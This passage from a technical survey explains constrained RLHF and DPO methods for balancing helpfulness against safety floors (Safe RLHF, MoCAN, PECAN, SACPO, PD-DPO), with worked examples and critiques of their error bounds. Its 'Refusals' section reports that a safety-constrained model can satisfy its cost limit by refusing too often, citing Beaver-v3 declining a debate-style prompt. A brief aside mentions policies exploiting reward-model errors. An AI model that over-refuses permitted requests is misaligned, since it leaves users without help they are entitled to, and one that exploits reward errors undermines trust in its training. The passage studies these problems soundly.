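Huang and colleagues estimate the slope from samples instead. They draw several responses to each prompt from the reference policy, score them with both reward models and give response i a weight w_i proportional to exp(r_λ(x, a_i)/η), scaled so that the weights for each prompt sum to 1. The estimated slope is then

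average over prompts of Σ_i w_i · r₂(x, a_i), minus the floor.

The trainer can reuse the same scored responses for every value of λ, so the search needs no training or further text generation. But the estimate is biased, because each weight is a ratio with an estimated denominator.

The two-response example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the trainer has unlimited prompts but draws only two responses to each. A quarter of the prompts get two copies of A, a quarter get two copies of B, and half get one of each. Reweighting can change the average only for prompts with one of each, so the estimated probability of B is 0.25 + 0.5σ(λ − 1). This reaches the floor of 0.4 at λ = 0.153. The Gibbs policy at that multiplier gives B only 30% of the time, so the group is 0.1 below its floor even though the estimated probability meets it exactly.

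With a floor of 0.7, the estimated multiplier is instead too large, at 3.20 when 1.85 would be enough. In both cases, a small sample pulls the estimated reward towards the reference policy's average of 0.5. The multiplier is therefore too small when the floor is below that average and too large when it is above.

Huang and colleagues observed the second kind of error. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, their fitted multipliers were too large, especially for demanding safety margins, which they describe as conservative. A group whose floor only protects it from losing too much is subject to the first kind of error, where a small sample makes the multiplier too small. Adding prompts doesn't remove the bias from having too few responses per prompt. In their experiment with 128 responses per prompt, the multiplier stabilized at about 600 prompts for reasonably large margins, and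 they advise prioritizing the number of responses over the number of prompts.

In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) bound the resulting error in λ. They limit expected cost, which is equivalent to setting a floor on expected negative cost. They hold the sampled responses fixed, which keeps the estimated dual convex, and find its minimum by binary search. The part of their error bound that comes from sampling responses shrinks as one over the square root of the number per prompt, but its constant is so large that with η = 1, rewards and costs between −1 and 1, and multipliers up to 2, it takes about 6.7 billion responses per prompt to bring that term down to 1. The theorem shows that the estimate becomes accurate with enough samples, but it doesn't help in choosing how many to draw.

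Their method leaves the language model's weights unchanged and chooses outputs by their score r − λc, the reward minus λ times the cost. In its most successful form, best-of-N sampling, the model writes N complete responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-N sampling is not the Gibbs policy, so the calibrated multiplier does not in general correspond to the constrained optimum, although Chittepu and colleagues say that it does so directly. In the two-response example at λ = 0.595, A scores 1 and B scores 0.595, so the system outputs B only when every sample is B. This happens 25% of the time with two samples and 6% with four, but the constraint requires at least 40%. Drawing one of many candidates at random according to the weights w_i would come closer to the constrained optimum.

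In Chittepu and colleagues' experiments on two 3-billion-parameter models, the calibrated multiplier fell near the point where best-of-N responses first satisfied the cost limit. This is useful evidence about those models and score functions, but the theorem doesn't explain it. When GPT-4o-mini rated the Llama model's responses, changing λ made little difference to helpfulness or harmlessness. The researchers attribute this to the judge merging the two qualities, since its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models.

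The same score can also guide generation one token at a time, but the link to the constrained problem is even looser because the correct probability of the next token depends on every way the response could continue. Chittepu and colleagues therefore describe the multiplier as a heuristic for token-level methods.

### Training the model's weights

Most developers want a trained model rather than a rule for selecting its outputs. Strong duality may fail for a trained model, because it relies on the set of available policies being convex, so that any mixture of two available policies is also available. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) notes that the problem is no longer concave when the variables are a network's weights instead of the policy's probabilities.

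As an extreme case, suppose the model in the two-response example can only give A every time or B every time. With a floor of 0.4 and η = 1, it has to give B every time, for an objective of −0.693. No multiplier makes it give B 40% of the time. The lowest dual bound, at λ = 1 where A and B tie, is −0.093, which is 0.6 above the best value the model can achieve while meeting the floor.

Real language models can mix their responses, so their gap should be much smaller. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to write database queries under constraints, includes a theorem relating the gap to how closely the model can represent arbitrary policies. If the model can represent them all, the gap is zero, even though the problem isn't convex in the weights. The theorem is reassuring about what a large network could do in principle, but an optimiser may still fail to find the right weights.

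Retraining a language model for each trial value of the multiplier λ takes a lot of compute. Huang and colleagues avoid this by first using sampled responses to set λ, then training the model once. The more common primal-dual approach adjusts the model and λ together, so the model is never fully trained for the current λ.

Updating the policy and λ at the same time can cause cycles. When the group falls short of its target, λ rises, the policy overcorrects, λ falls and the shortfall returns. Li and colleagues show that in the simplest such problem, with no penalty term, the ordinary updates spiral away from the solution. The standard guarantee then covers only the average of all the policies visited. If a run alternated between policies that favor group B 0% and 80% of the time, the average would be 40%, but whichever policy the developer released would be wrong. A KL penalty can damp the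 cycles if the steps are small enough, so cycles are possible in alignment but not inevitable.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, study the middle ground for constrained Markov decision processes. In a test with two actions and one constraint, an existing primal-dual method kept oscillating, while their regularised version converged with a single policy update per multiplier update. They also prove that, with K policy updates each time and a good initial policy, the total work needed for an error of ε grows roughly as

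(1/ε)^(2 + 3/2^K).

The exponent is 3.5 with one policy update between changes in λ, 2.75 with two and about 2.4 with three, and it approaches 2 as the policy gets closer to fully trained at each value of λ. These are worst-case rates for policies that store a probability for each action in each state, so they don't predict how much training a language model would need. But they suggest that a few extra policy updates between changes in λ can give much of the benefit of Algorithm 1's exact approach.

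### Penalties other than KL

The KL penalty gives the method its simple formulas, but it may not penalise responses that the data barely cover heavily enough. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that it is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in an offline reward model. They favour a penalty based on Pearson's chi-squared divergence. If a policy raises a response's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 and scales the others down in proportion, the KL divergence is about 2.8 and the chi-squared divergence is about 249.

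Both belong to a family called f-divergences:

D_f(π ‖ π₀) = Σ_a π₀(a | x) · f(π(a | x)/π₀(a | x)),

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. KL uses f(t) = t log t, and Pearson's divergence uses f(t) = (t − 1)². For a strictly convex, smooth f, Latham and Moharrami show that the best policy at a fixed λ is

π_λ(a | x) = π₀(a | x) · ψ((r_λ(x, a) − τ_x)/η).

Here ψ is the inverse of the derivative of f, set to zero where the inverse would fall below zero, and τ_x is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to 1. For KL, ψ is an exponential and the formula reduces to the Gibbs policy. For Pearson's divergence it becomes

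π_λ(a | x) = π₀(a | x) · max{0, 1 + (r_λ(x, a) − τ_x)/(2η)}.

Under the Pearson policy, probabilities change linearly with reward, and a response with a low enough reward gets probability zero. In the two-response example, at η = 0.1 and λ = 0, the KL policy gives B about once in 22,000 answers, while the Pearson policy never does. Raising λ has no effect on the Pearson policy until λ passes 0.6. The probability of B then rises linearly, reaching the floor of 0.4 at λ = 0.92 and 1 at λ = 1.4.

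The dual is still convex, and its slope is still the group's expected reward minus the floor. But g is now linear wherever the policy doesn't change with λ, so it can lack the strictly positive curvature that KL provides, and several multipliers may be optimal. This doesn't cause a problem in the example. With L = 1.25, Algorithm 1 moves λ from 0 to 0.32, 0.64 and then exactly 0.92. A floor of 1, which no finite multiplier could reach under KL, is now attainable at λ = 1.4.

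Replacing KL with a general f-divergence also has practical drawbacks. The KL normaliser is a single sum, whereas a general f-divergence may require a separate search for τ_x for every prompt and every value of λ. The safe step size is also no longer automatic. Latham and Moharrami's general upper bound on the curvature is inversely proportional to the smallest value of f″ over the probability ratios a policy could reach. For Pearson's divergence, f″ is always 2, but for forward KL, where f(t) = −log t, it can be as small as the square of the smallest reference probability, which is practically zero for long text. The KL-based bound on how much the target population loses also needs a replacement.

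*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids disappearing responses by restricting its analysis to penalties that leave every response some probability. KL and forward KL qualify, but Pearson's divergence doesn't. Adding KL to Pearson's divergence, as Huang, Zhan and colleagues do, gives f(t) = t log t + (t − 1)², which qualifies. It still penalises large departures heavily, and f″ never falls below 2, so the trainer has a safe step size. However, ψ no longer has an elementary formula, so the trainer has to compute it numerically.

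## Training with learned reward and cost models

After fitting reward and cost models, a trainer still has to train the language model using the multiplier λ. The trainer can adjust λ during training, fix it beforehand, or correct it between training runs.

### Safe RLHF: adjusting the multiplier during training

Safe RLHF, the method that Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, adjusts λ as training proceeds. Its reward model R is an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to helpfulness comparisons. Its cost model C uses harmlessness comparisons together with the safe or unsafe label on each response. If annotators judged y_w more harmful than y_l, the loss for that pair is

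−log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_w · C(y_w)) − log σ(s_l · C(y_l)),

where s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term ranks the two responses, and the added terms push each of them to the correct side of zero. Two harmful responses should therefore both get positive costs, with the worse one higher. Dai and colleagues interpret the added terms as comparisons with an imaginary borderline response whose cost is exactly zero, so the Bradley–Terry model still applies.

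The method needs both kinds of label. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less. Without the safety labels, there would be no way to check during training whether the policy met its limit, so λ would have to stay fixed.

The limit applies to the average cost, which is an imperfect measure of how often responses are harmful. A cost of −3 means a roughly 5% chance that an annotator would call the response harmful. But the average is also −3 if three-quarters of responses have a cost of −5 and the rest have a cost of +3, in which case a quarter of the responses are probably harmful. Chittepu and colleagues describe two later methods that change the constraint. HC-RLHF requires it to hold with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

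During training, the policy writes responses, both models score them, and PPO makes responses more likely when they have a high value of

(R − λC) / (1 + λ) − (β/2) · log(π/π₀).

Dividing by 1 + λ stops the scores from growing as λ rises, but it also makes the effective weight on the KL penalty depend on λ. Multiplying the expression by 1 + λ shows that this weight is (1 + λ)β/2. With β = 0.1, the value Dai and colleagues used, the weight is 0.05 when λ is 0, 0.1 when λ is 1 and 0.2 when λ is 3. A run that needs a large multiplier therefore stays closer to the reference policy than one would expect from β alone.

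The multiplier changes according to

log λ_new = log λ + α · λ · (recent average cost − limit),

where α is a learning rate. Using the logarithm keeps λ positive, but the extra factor of λ makes the response uneven. Suppose α is 0.01 and the average cost is 2 above the limit. A multiplier of 1 rises by about 0.02, one of 0.1 rises by only 0.0002, and one of 10 rises by more than 2. If λ has fallen during a long safe period, it will recover slowly when harmful responses return. The recent average adds a further delay, because it includes responses from earlier versions of the policy.

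Huang and colleagues object that this training is often unstable and sensitive to its settings. A PPO step doesn't find the best policy for the current λ, so the cost measured after it doesn't reliably show whether λ should rise or fall. Li and colleagues propose one remedy, optimistic updates, which anticipate the next step.

### What the three rounds achieved

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three successive rounds, producing Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round, they generated responses with the latest model, had annotators label them, fitted new reward and cost models and ran PPO. Each round's reference policy was the model from the round before, so the KL penalty limited each step but not the total distance from Alpaca-7B. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

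| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Pairs the cost model ranked correctly | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| Responses it put on the correct side of zero | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

On an evaluation set that the researchers built, annotators marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses as harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. In Elo ratings fitted to human judges' preferences, Beaver-v3 scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gaps correspond to win rates of about 89% and 80%. These results are stronger evidence than reward-model scores because people judged the responses.

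Separating the two criteria seems to have helped. Annotators agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% on a single overall preference. A model trained on those overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF.

The case for adjusting λ during training is weaker. Dai and colleagues compared the first round with seven runs with fixed cost weights from 0.01 to 100, and GPT-4 judged all seven worse overall. But with a KL penalty, a fixed weight equal to the right multiplier leads to the same best policy as adjusting λ. The difference must come from something else, such as gaps between the weights tested, the way the KL penalty changes with λ, or runs that stopped before converging.

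Wachi and colleagues warn against fixing λ, citing the scalarization fallacy. Without a KL penalty, the warning is right in the two-response example. The best policy always gives A when λ is below 1 and always gives B when λ is above 1. At λ = 1 every mixture is equally good, so no fixed λ makes the policy that gives B 40% of the time uniquely optimal. The KL penalty removes this problem by making the best policy unique for each λ, although the trainer still has to find the right λ.

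### Fixed labels and new responses

Safe RLHF can run on a fixed set of labels, because the reward and cost models, rather than people, score the new responses PPO needs. *BeaverTails* describes such a run, with both models trained beforehand and left unchanged. It reports lower costs after training, but the same cost model produced those figures. They show that PPO optimised the model's score, but people might still disagree about whether the responses were safer.

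The reduction to 2.45% depended on new labels in every round, so it isn't evidence about offline training. Some of the failures that these labels addressed would have been hard to anticipate. Beaver-v1's response to a question about the ideal murder weapon began with a refusal and then discussed suitable weapons. It also wrote a program, on request, that took race as the input and decided whether someone is a good government official. Offline training would have had to stop after the first round or continue with cost models trained without labels on these responses.

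Later work has commonly used the released reward and cost models to test new methods. Huang and colleagues used them, as did *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained a model with only 70 million parameters. Using the same reward and cost models makes methods easier to compare, but errors in those models affect all the methods.

### Refusals

A refusal usually has a low cost, so a policy can meet its cost limit by refusing too often. Dai and colleagues recognised that refusing can be safe but unhelpful, and relied on the helpfulness reward to discourage such refusals. They did not measure how often their models refused harmless requests.

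One of their examples suggests that this should have been tested. When asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 gave the kind of answer a student might prepare for a debate. The researchers counted this as a successful attack. Beaver-v3 declined and argued for wider access instead. Some users would welcome that refusal, but it would probably be useless to a debate coach.

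The harmful-response rate can't detect over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would score close to zero. The gain in helpfulness makes refusal on that scale unlikely, but the model could still refuse many prompts on a few subjects. If those subjects matter most to a protected group, a safety limit could make that group worse off. Detecting this would require testing the model on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and reporting the results separately for each group.

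### One-shot dualisation: setting the multiplier first

Huang and colleagues estimate λ before training the language model, so they don't have to adjust it during training. Their model-based method, MoCAN, estimates λ from samples of the reference policy, scored with a reward model r and a safety model g, which is the cost model with its sign reversed. MoCAN then generates artificial preferences between pairs of responses, using the combined reward r + λg in the Bradley–Terry formula, and trains the language model on these preferences with DPO.

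DPO replaces PPO with a supervised loss:

−log σ(β · h),

where h is again the log of π/π₀ for the preferred response minus the log of π/π₀ for the rejected one. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when β · h equals the difference in combined reward. This makes the model match the Gibbs policy for that λ.

In the two-response example, with β = 1, a floor of 0.4 and λ = 0.595, A's combined reward exceeds B's by 0.405. The artificial labels favour A 60% of the time, and the trained policy gives A equally often.

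With β = 0.1, the right λ is 0.959, and the gap in combined reward is only 0.041. The labels now favour A 51% of the time, and DPO magnifies this small difference into the same 60:40 policy. In a sample of 1,000 labels, an error of one standard deviation would produce a policy that gives B either 26% or 56% of the time, depending on the direction of the error. The trainer can remove this noise by training on the known probability, 0.51, instead of drawing labels from it. The noise matters less when the reward gaps are large compared with β.

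Huang and colleagues tested MoCAN on Alpaca-7B with about 27,000 training comparisons from an early version of PKU-SafeRLHF. They estimated the multiplier λ from 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each, for eight safety margins between −1.4 and 5.4. The predicted improvements closely matched the average scores of the trained models on held-out prompts, and the models nearly met their margins. This is good evidence that a multiplier calculated in advance can still work after training. But they used the same safety model to set λ and measure the result, so the test provides little evidence about whether people would find the responses safer.

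In a separate test with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, MoCAN was the safest method at any given level of helpfulness. The comparison included models trained with DPO on a single criterion and the released Beaver 1.0 model, but not later Beaver versions.

Huang and colleagues also prove that errors in r and g cause losses of the same order in the objective and the safety margin. They measure those errors on pairs of responses from the reference policy, which may rarely include the responses that the trained policy gives often. Suppose the safety model scores one response too high by 1 and scores all others correctly. If the reference policy gives that response once in 10,000 answers, the root-mean-square error on pairs is about 0.014. A trained policy that gave it half the time would have an average safety score 0.5 too high, about 35 times that error. The theorem's unspecified constant has to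 be large enough to cover cases like this. The theorem also assumes that the true optimal policy meets the constraint under the estimated safety model, which the trainer can't check.

The two-stage approach also works for the max-min objective. There, the first stage finds the weights on the groups' rewards, and the second trains one model with those weights. A trainer who hasn't decided between a floor and max-min can compare them using the same scored responses.

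### One-shot training without reward models

PECAN, the preference-based version, doesn't need separate reward and safety models. The trainer first uses DPO to train one language model on the helpfulness labels and another on the safety labels. If the safety-trained model π_g is the best policy for its own objective, it reveals the safety score up to a shift that depends only on the prompt:

g(x, y) = β · log(π_g(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x.

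The shift cancels when the constraint is a margin b over the reference policy, which becomes

E_π[log(π_g/π₀)] + KL(π₀ ‖ π_g) ≥ b/β.

All the quantities in this condition are probabilities that language models can compute. We can check the condition in the two-response example with β = 1. A model trained only for the protected group gives B 73% of the time. For a policy that gives B 40% of the time, the first term is −0.22 and the divergence is 0.12. Their sum, −0.10, equals the change in the group's reward from 0.5 to 0.4.

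PECAN then finds λ and trains the final model in the same way as MoCAN. With one constraint, it trains three language models in all, so "one-shot" describes only the final stage. In evaluations by GPT-4 Turbo, PECAN did slightly worse than MoCAN. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the first two models, whose log-probabilities did not match people's preferences accurately.

### When the language model can't match the ideal policy

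One-shot dualisation finds the multiplier for the ideal Gibbs policy. A real language model can represent only a limited set of policies, and that multiplier may not suit any of them.

Suppose two prompts are equally common. The protected group gains 1 from answer B on each. The target population doesn't care which answer it gets on the first prompt, but gains 4 from answer A on the second. With η = 1, an even reference policy and a floor of 0.4, the right multiplier for the ideal policy is 1.09. That policy gives B 75% of the time on the first prompt and 5% on the second, which averages to the required 40%.

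Now suppose the language model can't distinguish the prompts, so it must give B equally often on both. Training it with λ = 1.09 produces B only 29% of the time, which leaves the group 0.11 below its floor. Meeting the floor with this model requires λ = 1.595. The error would remain even with perfect reward models, unlimited samples and training that ran to completion.

The remedy is to search for λ with the language model itself. Li and colleagues describe a 2025 method that alternates between maximising the Lagrangian over the model's parameters and updating λ by descent on the dual. This is the loop of Algorithm 1 with the language model in place of the Gibbs policy. At each λ, the trainer optimises the model as fully as possible and estimates the protected group's average reward from newly generated responses.

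In the example, λ starts at 1.09 and, with the step size from Algorithm 1, moves to 1.54 and then 1.59. The three trained models give B 28.7%, 38.8% and 39.9% of the time.

The restriction to non-negative λ matters when the unconstrained model already exceeds the floor. If λ could become negative, training would reward the model for making the protected group worse off, until that group's reward fell to exactly the floor. Huang and colleagues criticise an earlier iterative method for omitting this restriction.

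### How large the gap can be

The algebra behind the Gibbs policy also gives the size of the loss. Let g(λ) be the ideal dual function, and let g_M(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that the language model can reach. For any λ,

g_M(λ) = g(λ) − η · δ(λ),

where δ(λ) is the smallest KL divergence from the ideal policy, KL(π ‖ π_λ), that any policy π available to the model can achieve. The function g_M is the maximum of a set of straight lines in λ, one for each available policy, so it is convex however complicated the network is. If the trainer could always find the best parameters for each λ, the search for the multiplier would remain easy.

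Let λ_M be the multiplier that minimises g_M. Then

min g − η · δ(λ_M) ≤ min g_M ≤ min g.

The lowest ideal bound, min g, equals the best value that any policy can achieve while meeting the floor. In the two-prompt example, min g is 1.587 and min g_M is 1.180. The difference, 0.407, is within the formula's limit of 0.422. Adjusting λ makes the policy meet the floor again but can't recover this loss, because the model still can't distinguish the prompts.

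A trainer who keeps the ideal multiplier λ* faces a different risk. By Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much two distributions can differ when their KL divergence is small, the protected group falls short of its floor by at most

W · √(δ(λ*)/2),

where W is the difference between the highest and lowest values of its reward. This bound can be loose: in the example it allows a shortfall of 0.43, and the actual one is 0.11. It also grows quickly with the length of a response, because KL divergence adds up over tokens. An average divergence of only 0.001 per token gives 0.3 over 300 tokens, enough to allow a shortfall of 0.39 when W is 1. The bound therefore can't assure a trainer that the model has met its floor, and the trainer has to measure the result.

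Iterating may not be enough on its own, because the group's reward can jump past the floor as λ changes, so that no single trained model meets it exactly. If the models on either side of the jump give the group rewards of 0.3 and 0.5, the developer can meet a floor of 0.4 by randomly sending half of all requests to each model. The KL penalty for this mixture is no larger than the average of the two models' penalties, but the developer has to run both models.

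### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in how many times they train the language model and which responses they need.

| Method | Training the language model | Responses to score | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | One PPO run per round | New ones throughout training | λ and the policy may not settle |
| MoCAN | One DPO run | Many per prompt from the reference policy | λ may not suit the trained model |
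| PECAN | One DPO run per criterion, then a final run | Many per prompt from the reference policy | Errors in the first models affect λ and the final labels |
| Iterative dual training | One run for each value of λ | New ones after each run | Cost, and incomplete training at each λ |

MoCAN is the sensible starting point for a trainer with good reward models and a fixed set of labels. Most of the work before training is generating and scoring responses, and the same scores can be used to test many floors. After training, the trainer should check the protected group's average score on the model's responses to new prompts. In the two-response example, the trainer could estimate the probability of B to within about 3 percentage points from 1,000 responses, which is enough to detect a shortfall of 0.11 but not one of 0.01.

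If the shortfall is larger than the measurement error, the trainer can raise λ and continue training from the existing model, which turns the one-shot method into the iterative one. This takes less training than starting from an arbitrary λ, and Huang and colleagues' results suggest that few corrections may be needed when there is one constraint and the language model is flexible.

Safe RLHF makes more sense for a developer who already runs PPO and can collect new labels between rounds. With fixed labels, PPO still samples new responses and can find good ones that the reference policy rarely gives, but the reward and cost models are least reliable on those responses.

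Two responses per prompt are too few to estimate λ reliably, so a trainer who has only the recorded pairs and can't generate or score other responses should not use any of these methods to set it.

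## Training directly on the comparisons

Some methods skip the reward models and adjust the language model's probabilities until they fit the labels. The trainer then has fewer models to fit but no separate score for checking the floor.

### DPO and the missing labels

DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, relies on the fact that the Gibbs policy for a reward r determines r up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. PECAN also uses this fact.

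r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

The shift cancels when people compare two responses to the same prompt, so the trainer can fit the policy directly to their choices.

Constrained training needs the Gibbs policy for r₁ + λr₂, but no annotators labelled comparisons according to that sum. The target population's labels reflect r₁ and the protected group's labels reflect r₂. Running DPO on both sets together pools the labels, which doesn't produce the policy for the sum. MoCAN and C-DPO use learned reward models to create new labels, so the trainer has to fit the reward models that DPO normally avoids.

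Suitable labels already exist for λ = 1. Suppose both groups label the same pairs, and the trainer keeps only the pairs on which they agree. If the two labels on a pair are independent, the odds that the first response was chosen in a kept pair are the product of the two groups' odds. The kept labels therefore follow a Bradley–Terry model with reward r₁ + r₂. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried this on a toy problem and found that it missed most of the best available trade-offs, as we would expect when λ is fixed. In the two-response example, this method gives an even split whatever the floor.

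### SACPO: one group, then the other

Wachi and colleagues avoid the missing labels by training in two steps. The best constrained policy is proportional to π₀ · exp((r₁ + λr₂)/β), and the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so

π(y | x) ∝ [π₀(y | x) · exp(r₁(x, y)/β)] · exp(λ · r₂(x, y)/β).

Apart from a factor that depends only on the prompt, the part in brackets is π₁, the best policy for the target population alone. The whole expression is therefore the Gibbs policy for r₂, with π₁ as its reference policy and β/λ as its KL weight. The trainer can run DPO on the target population's labels to get π₁, then run it again on the protected group's labels with the loss

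−log σ( (β/λ) · [log(π(y_w | x) / π₁(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π₁(y_l | x))] ).

This two-step method is called SACPO. In the two-response example with β = 1 and a floor of 0.4, the right λ is 0.595. The first step gives B a probability of 27%. The second step multiplies the odds of B by e^0.595, or 1.81, which raises its probability to 40%.

In theory, the order of the two training stages doesn't affect the result. If the model is trained for the protected group first, with weight β/λ, it produces B 64% of the time, and training it next for the target population, with weight β, lowers that to 40%.

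The derivation works only for the KL penalty. With Pearson's chi-squared penalty, the target population's best policy can give B zero probability, and reweighting that policy in a second step can't make that probability positive.

Neither step estimates λ. Wachi and colleagues tested a range of values for β/λ because they considered updating λ during training too slow and the evaluations this required too noisy. A trainer could instead estimate r₂ from the two trained models, since r₂ equals (β/λ) · log(π/π₁) up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. As with PECAN, subtracting the estimate's average over the starting model's responses from its average over the trained model's responses gives the change in the protected group's reward, but not its absolute level. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the DPO training worked.

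### What the SACPO bounds say

Suppose each estimated reward is within e₁ or e₂ of the true one for every response, the trainer uses λ̂ when the right multiplier is λ*, and B limits the length of the reward weights. If the trained policy meets the floor according to the estimated r₂, Wachi and colleagues' bound on the true shortfall becomes

e₂ · exp( (2/β) · (e₁ + λ*e₂ + B · |λ* − λ̂|) ).

With both errors at 0.1, λ* = λ̂ = 1 and β = 1, the bound is 0.15. At β = 0.1, the value used in most of the experiments, the bound is 5.5, which is too large to be useful for rewards between −1 and 1. If λ̂ is also wrong by 0.5, the bound exceeds 100,000. The trainer doesn't know λ*, so they can't compute the bound.

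The exponential isn't needed here. If the estimated r₂ is within e₂ of the truth for every response, its average under any policy is also within e₂ of the true average. The true shortfall is therefore at most 0.1 in all three cases. The bound is larger because the proof expresses the error in terms of the optimal policy's responses instead of the trained policy's.

The exponential reflects a real difficulty in finding the right policy. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.05 in the protected group's reward gap changes the probability of B from 40% to 29% or 52%, depending on the error's direction.

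A more serious problem is that the bound on the target population's loss doesn't shrink to zero even with perfect rewards and the right multiplier. The remaining term, λ* · (B − J_min), is 0.36 in the two-response example at β = 1, whereas the untrained model's loss is only 0.08.

### Averaging weights, and the results

P-SACPO reduces the compute needed to try different multipliers. The trainer makes one model for the target population alone and another with a deliberately large multiplier, λ̄, then averages their weights in proportions 1 − q and q. If averaging the weights also averaged the log-probabilities, the result would be the ideal policy for a multiplier of qλ̄, but a neural network's log-probabilities aren't linear in its weights. Agnihotri and colleagues give a small two-layer network in which no average of the models trained on single objectives produces the best policy for a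 particular mixture of those objectives. P-SACPO averages a slightly different set of models, but its averages may also miss the best policy, so the trainer has to test each one.

Wachi and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF and asked GPT-4 to compare the resulting models with the original. They measured helpfulness on 129 benign prompts and safety on 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Using separate prompts was sensible, since they had noticed that GPT-4 overrated the helpfulness of safe models on prompts of the second kind.

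SACPO beat the released Safe RLHF models on both criteria when the second step used DPO on safety labels, even though the second and third Safe RLHF models had additional rounds of labelling. The first step worked with either DPO or Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad. Using KTO for the safety step gave much worse results, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. So there are practical limits on combining different kinds of data.

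The order of training for helpfulness and safety usually made little difference, but training for safety first did noticeably worse at β/λ = 0.01. Wachi and colleagues suggest this happened because the model couldn't represent the ideal policy or because DPO didn't fully optimise it. P-SACPO outperformed a simple average of a helpfulness-trained model and a safety-trained one. With only 83 safety prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so small differences between variants may be due to chance.

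### PD-DPO: updating the multiplier

Wei and colleagues start from the same Gibbs policy but solve for the cost c, which is −r₂ in the notation used here:

c(x, y) = (1/λ) · [ r₁(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) − β · log Z(x) ].

They put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model for the safety labels and replace r₁ with β · log(π₁/π₀), which a first round of DPO provides. If y_h is the response that annotators judged more harmful and y_s the safer one, the loss is

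−log σ( (β/λ) · [log(π₁(y_h | x) / π(y_h | x)) − log(π₁(y_s | x) / π(y_s | x))] ).

Wei and colleagues present this objective as different from SACPO's. For any given λ, however, the two are identical: π₀ has cancelled, and swapping the two terms in the brackets gives SACPO's second loss. What PD-DPO adds is a way to update λ, using the safe and unsafe labels:

1. Train π₁ on the helpfulness comparisons.
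2. Sample responses from the reference policy and collect one or more safe-or-unsafe labels for each.
3. Train a policy π_k with the loss above at the current multiplier, λ_k.
4. Estimate the policy's average cost from the labelled responses, giving each response the weight π_k/π₀.
5. Raise λ in proportion to the estimated cost, or lower it if the cost is negative, and keep it between λ_min and 2ρ. Return to step 3.

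As in Safe RLHF, the cost of a response is the log-odds that an annotator would call it unsafe. The weights in step 4 correct for the responses coming from the reference policy. The lower limit λ_min must be positive because the loss divides by λ. Slater's condition gives the upper limit ρ on the optimal multiplier.

After K rounds, the algorithm returns an equal mixture of all K policies. Wei and colleagues prove that the mixture's constraint violation and its loss of utility are both limited by these sources of error:

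- stopping after K rounds, an error that shrinks as 1/√K;
- labelling only N reference responses, an error that shrinks as 1/√N but grows with the largest weight π_k/π₀;
- collecting only M labels per response, an error that shrinks as 1/√M but grows exponentially with the largest possible cost;
- learning r₁ and c from comparisons that cover some responses poorly;
- keeping λ above zero, which affects only the loss of utility and is proportional to λ_min.

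Unlike SACPO's bound, this one doesn't depend on how close the trainer's initial guess is to the right λ. But it treats every prompt–response pair as a separate quantity to learn, and its second and fourth terms include the number of such pairs, which is enormous for language. The theorem's general limit on the weights is also too large to be useful. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, ρ = 1 and β = 0.1, it is e^60, or about 10²⁶. The theorem shows that the method is sound for small problems with plenty of data, but it doesn't give a usable guarantee for a language model.

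The weights also can't account for harmful responses that are missing from the reference sample. If the reference policy gives a certain kind of harmful response once in 10,000 answers, a set of 2,048 reference responses has about an 81% chance of containing none. The cost estimate then leaves out that kind of response, however often the trained policy gives it.

### How PD-DPO worked in practice

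The version of PD-DPO that Wei and colleagues tested differs from the algorithm in the theorem. It starts from a model already trained at λ = 2, continues for 20 steps and updates λ from 1,024 fixed records, each with two labelled responses. Each response has only one safety label, so its estimated probability of being unsafe is always 0 or 1. The log-odds would be infinite, so Wei and colleagues cap the cost at ±C_max. The cost estimate then becomes C_max times the difference between the weighted shares of unsafe and safe responses. The tested version therefore limits the share of unsafe responses, which is a different constraint from limiting average cost, though arguably a more useful one.

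The trained policy's average cost also didn't match the numerical limit. A cost of zero marks a borderline response, so a limit of 1.2 ought to allow responses that are harmful on average. With that limit, the policy's responses had an average cost of −10.1 under a separate cost model, far on the safe side. Lowering the limit to 1.16 changed the average to −12.2, and raising it to 1.40 changed it to −0.8. A trainer can adjust the limit to trade helpfulness against safety, but can't choose it in advance and expect the cost to match.

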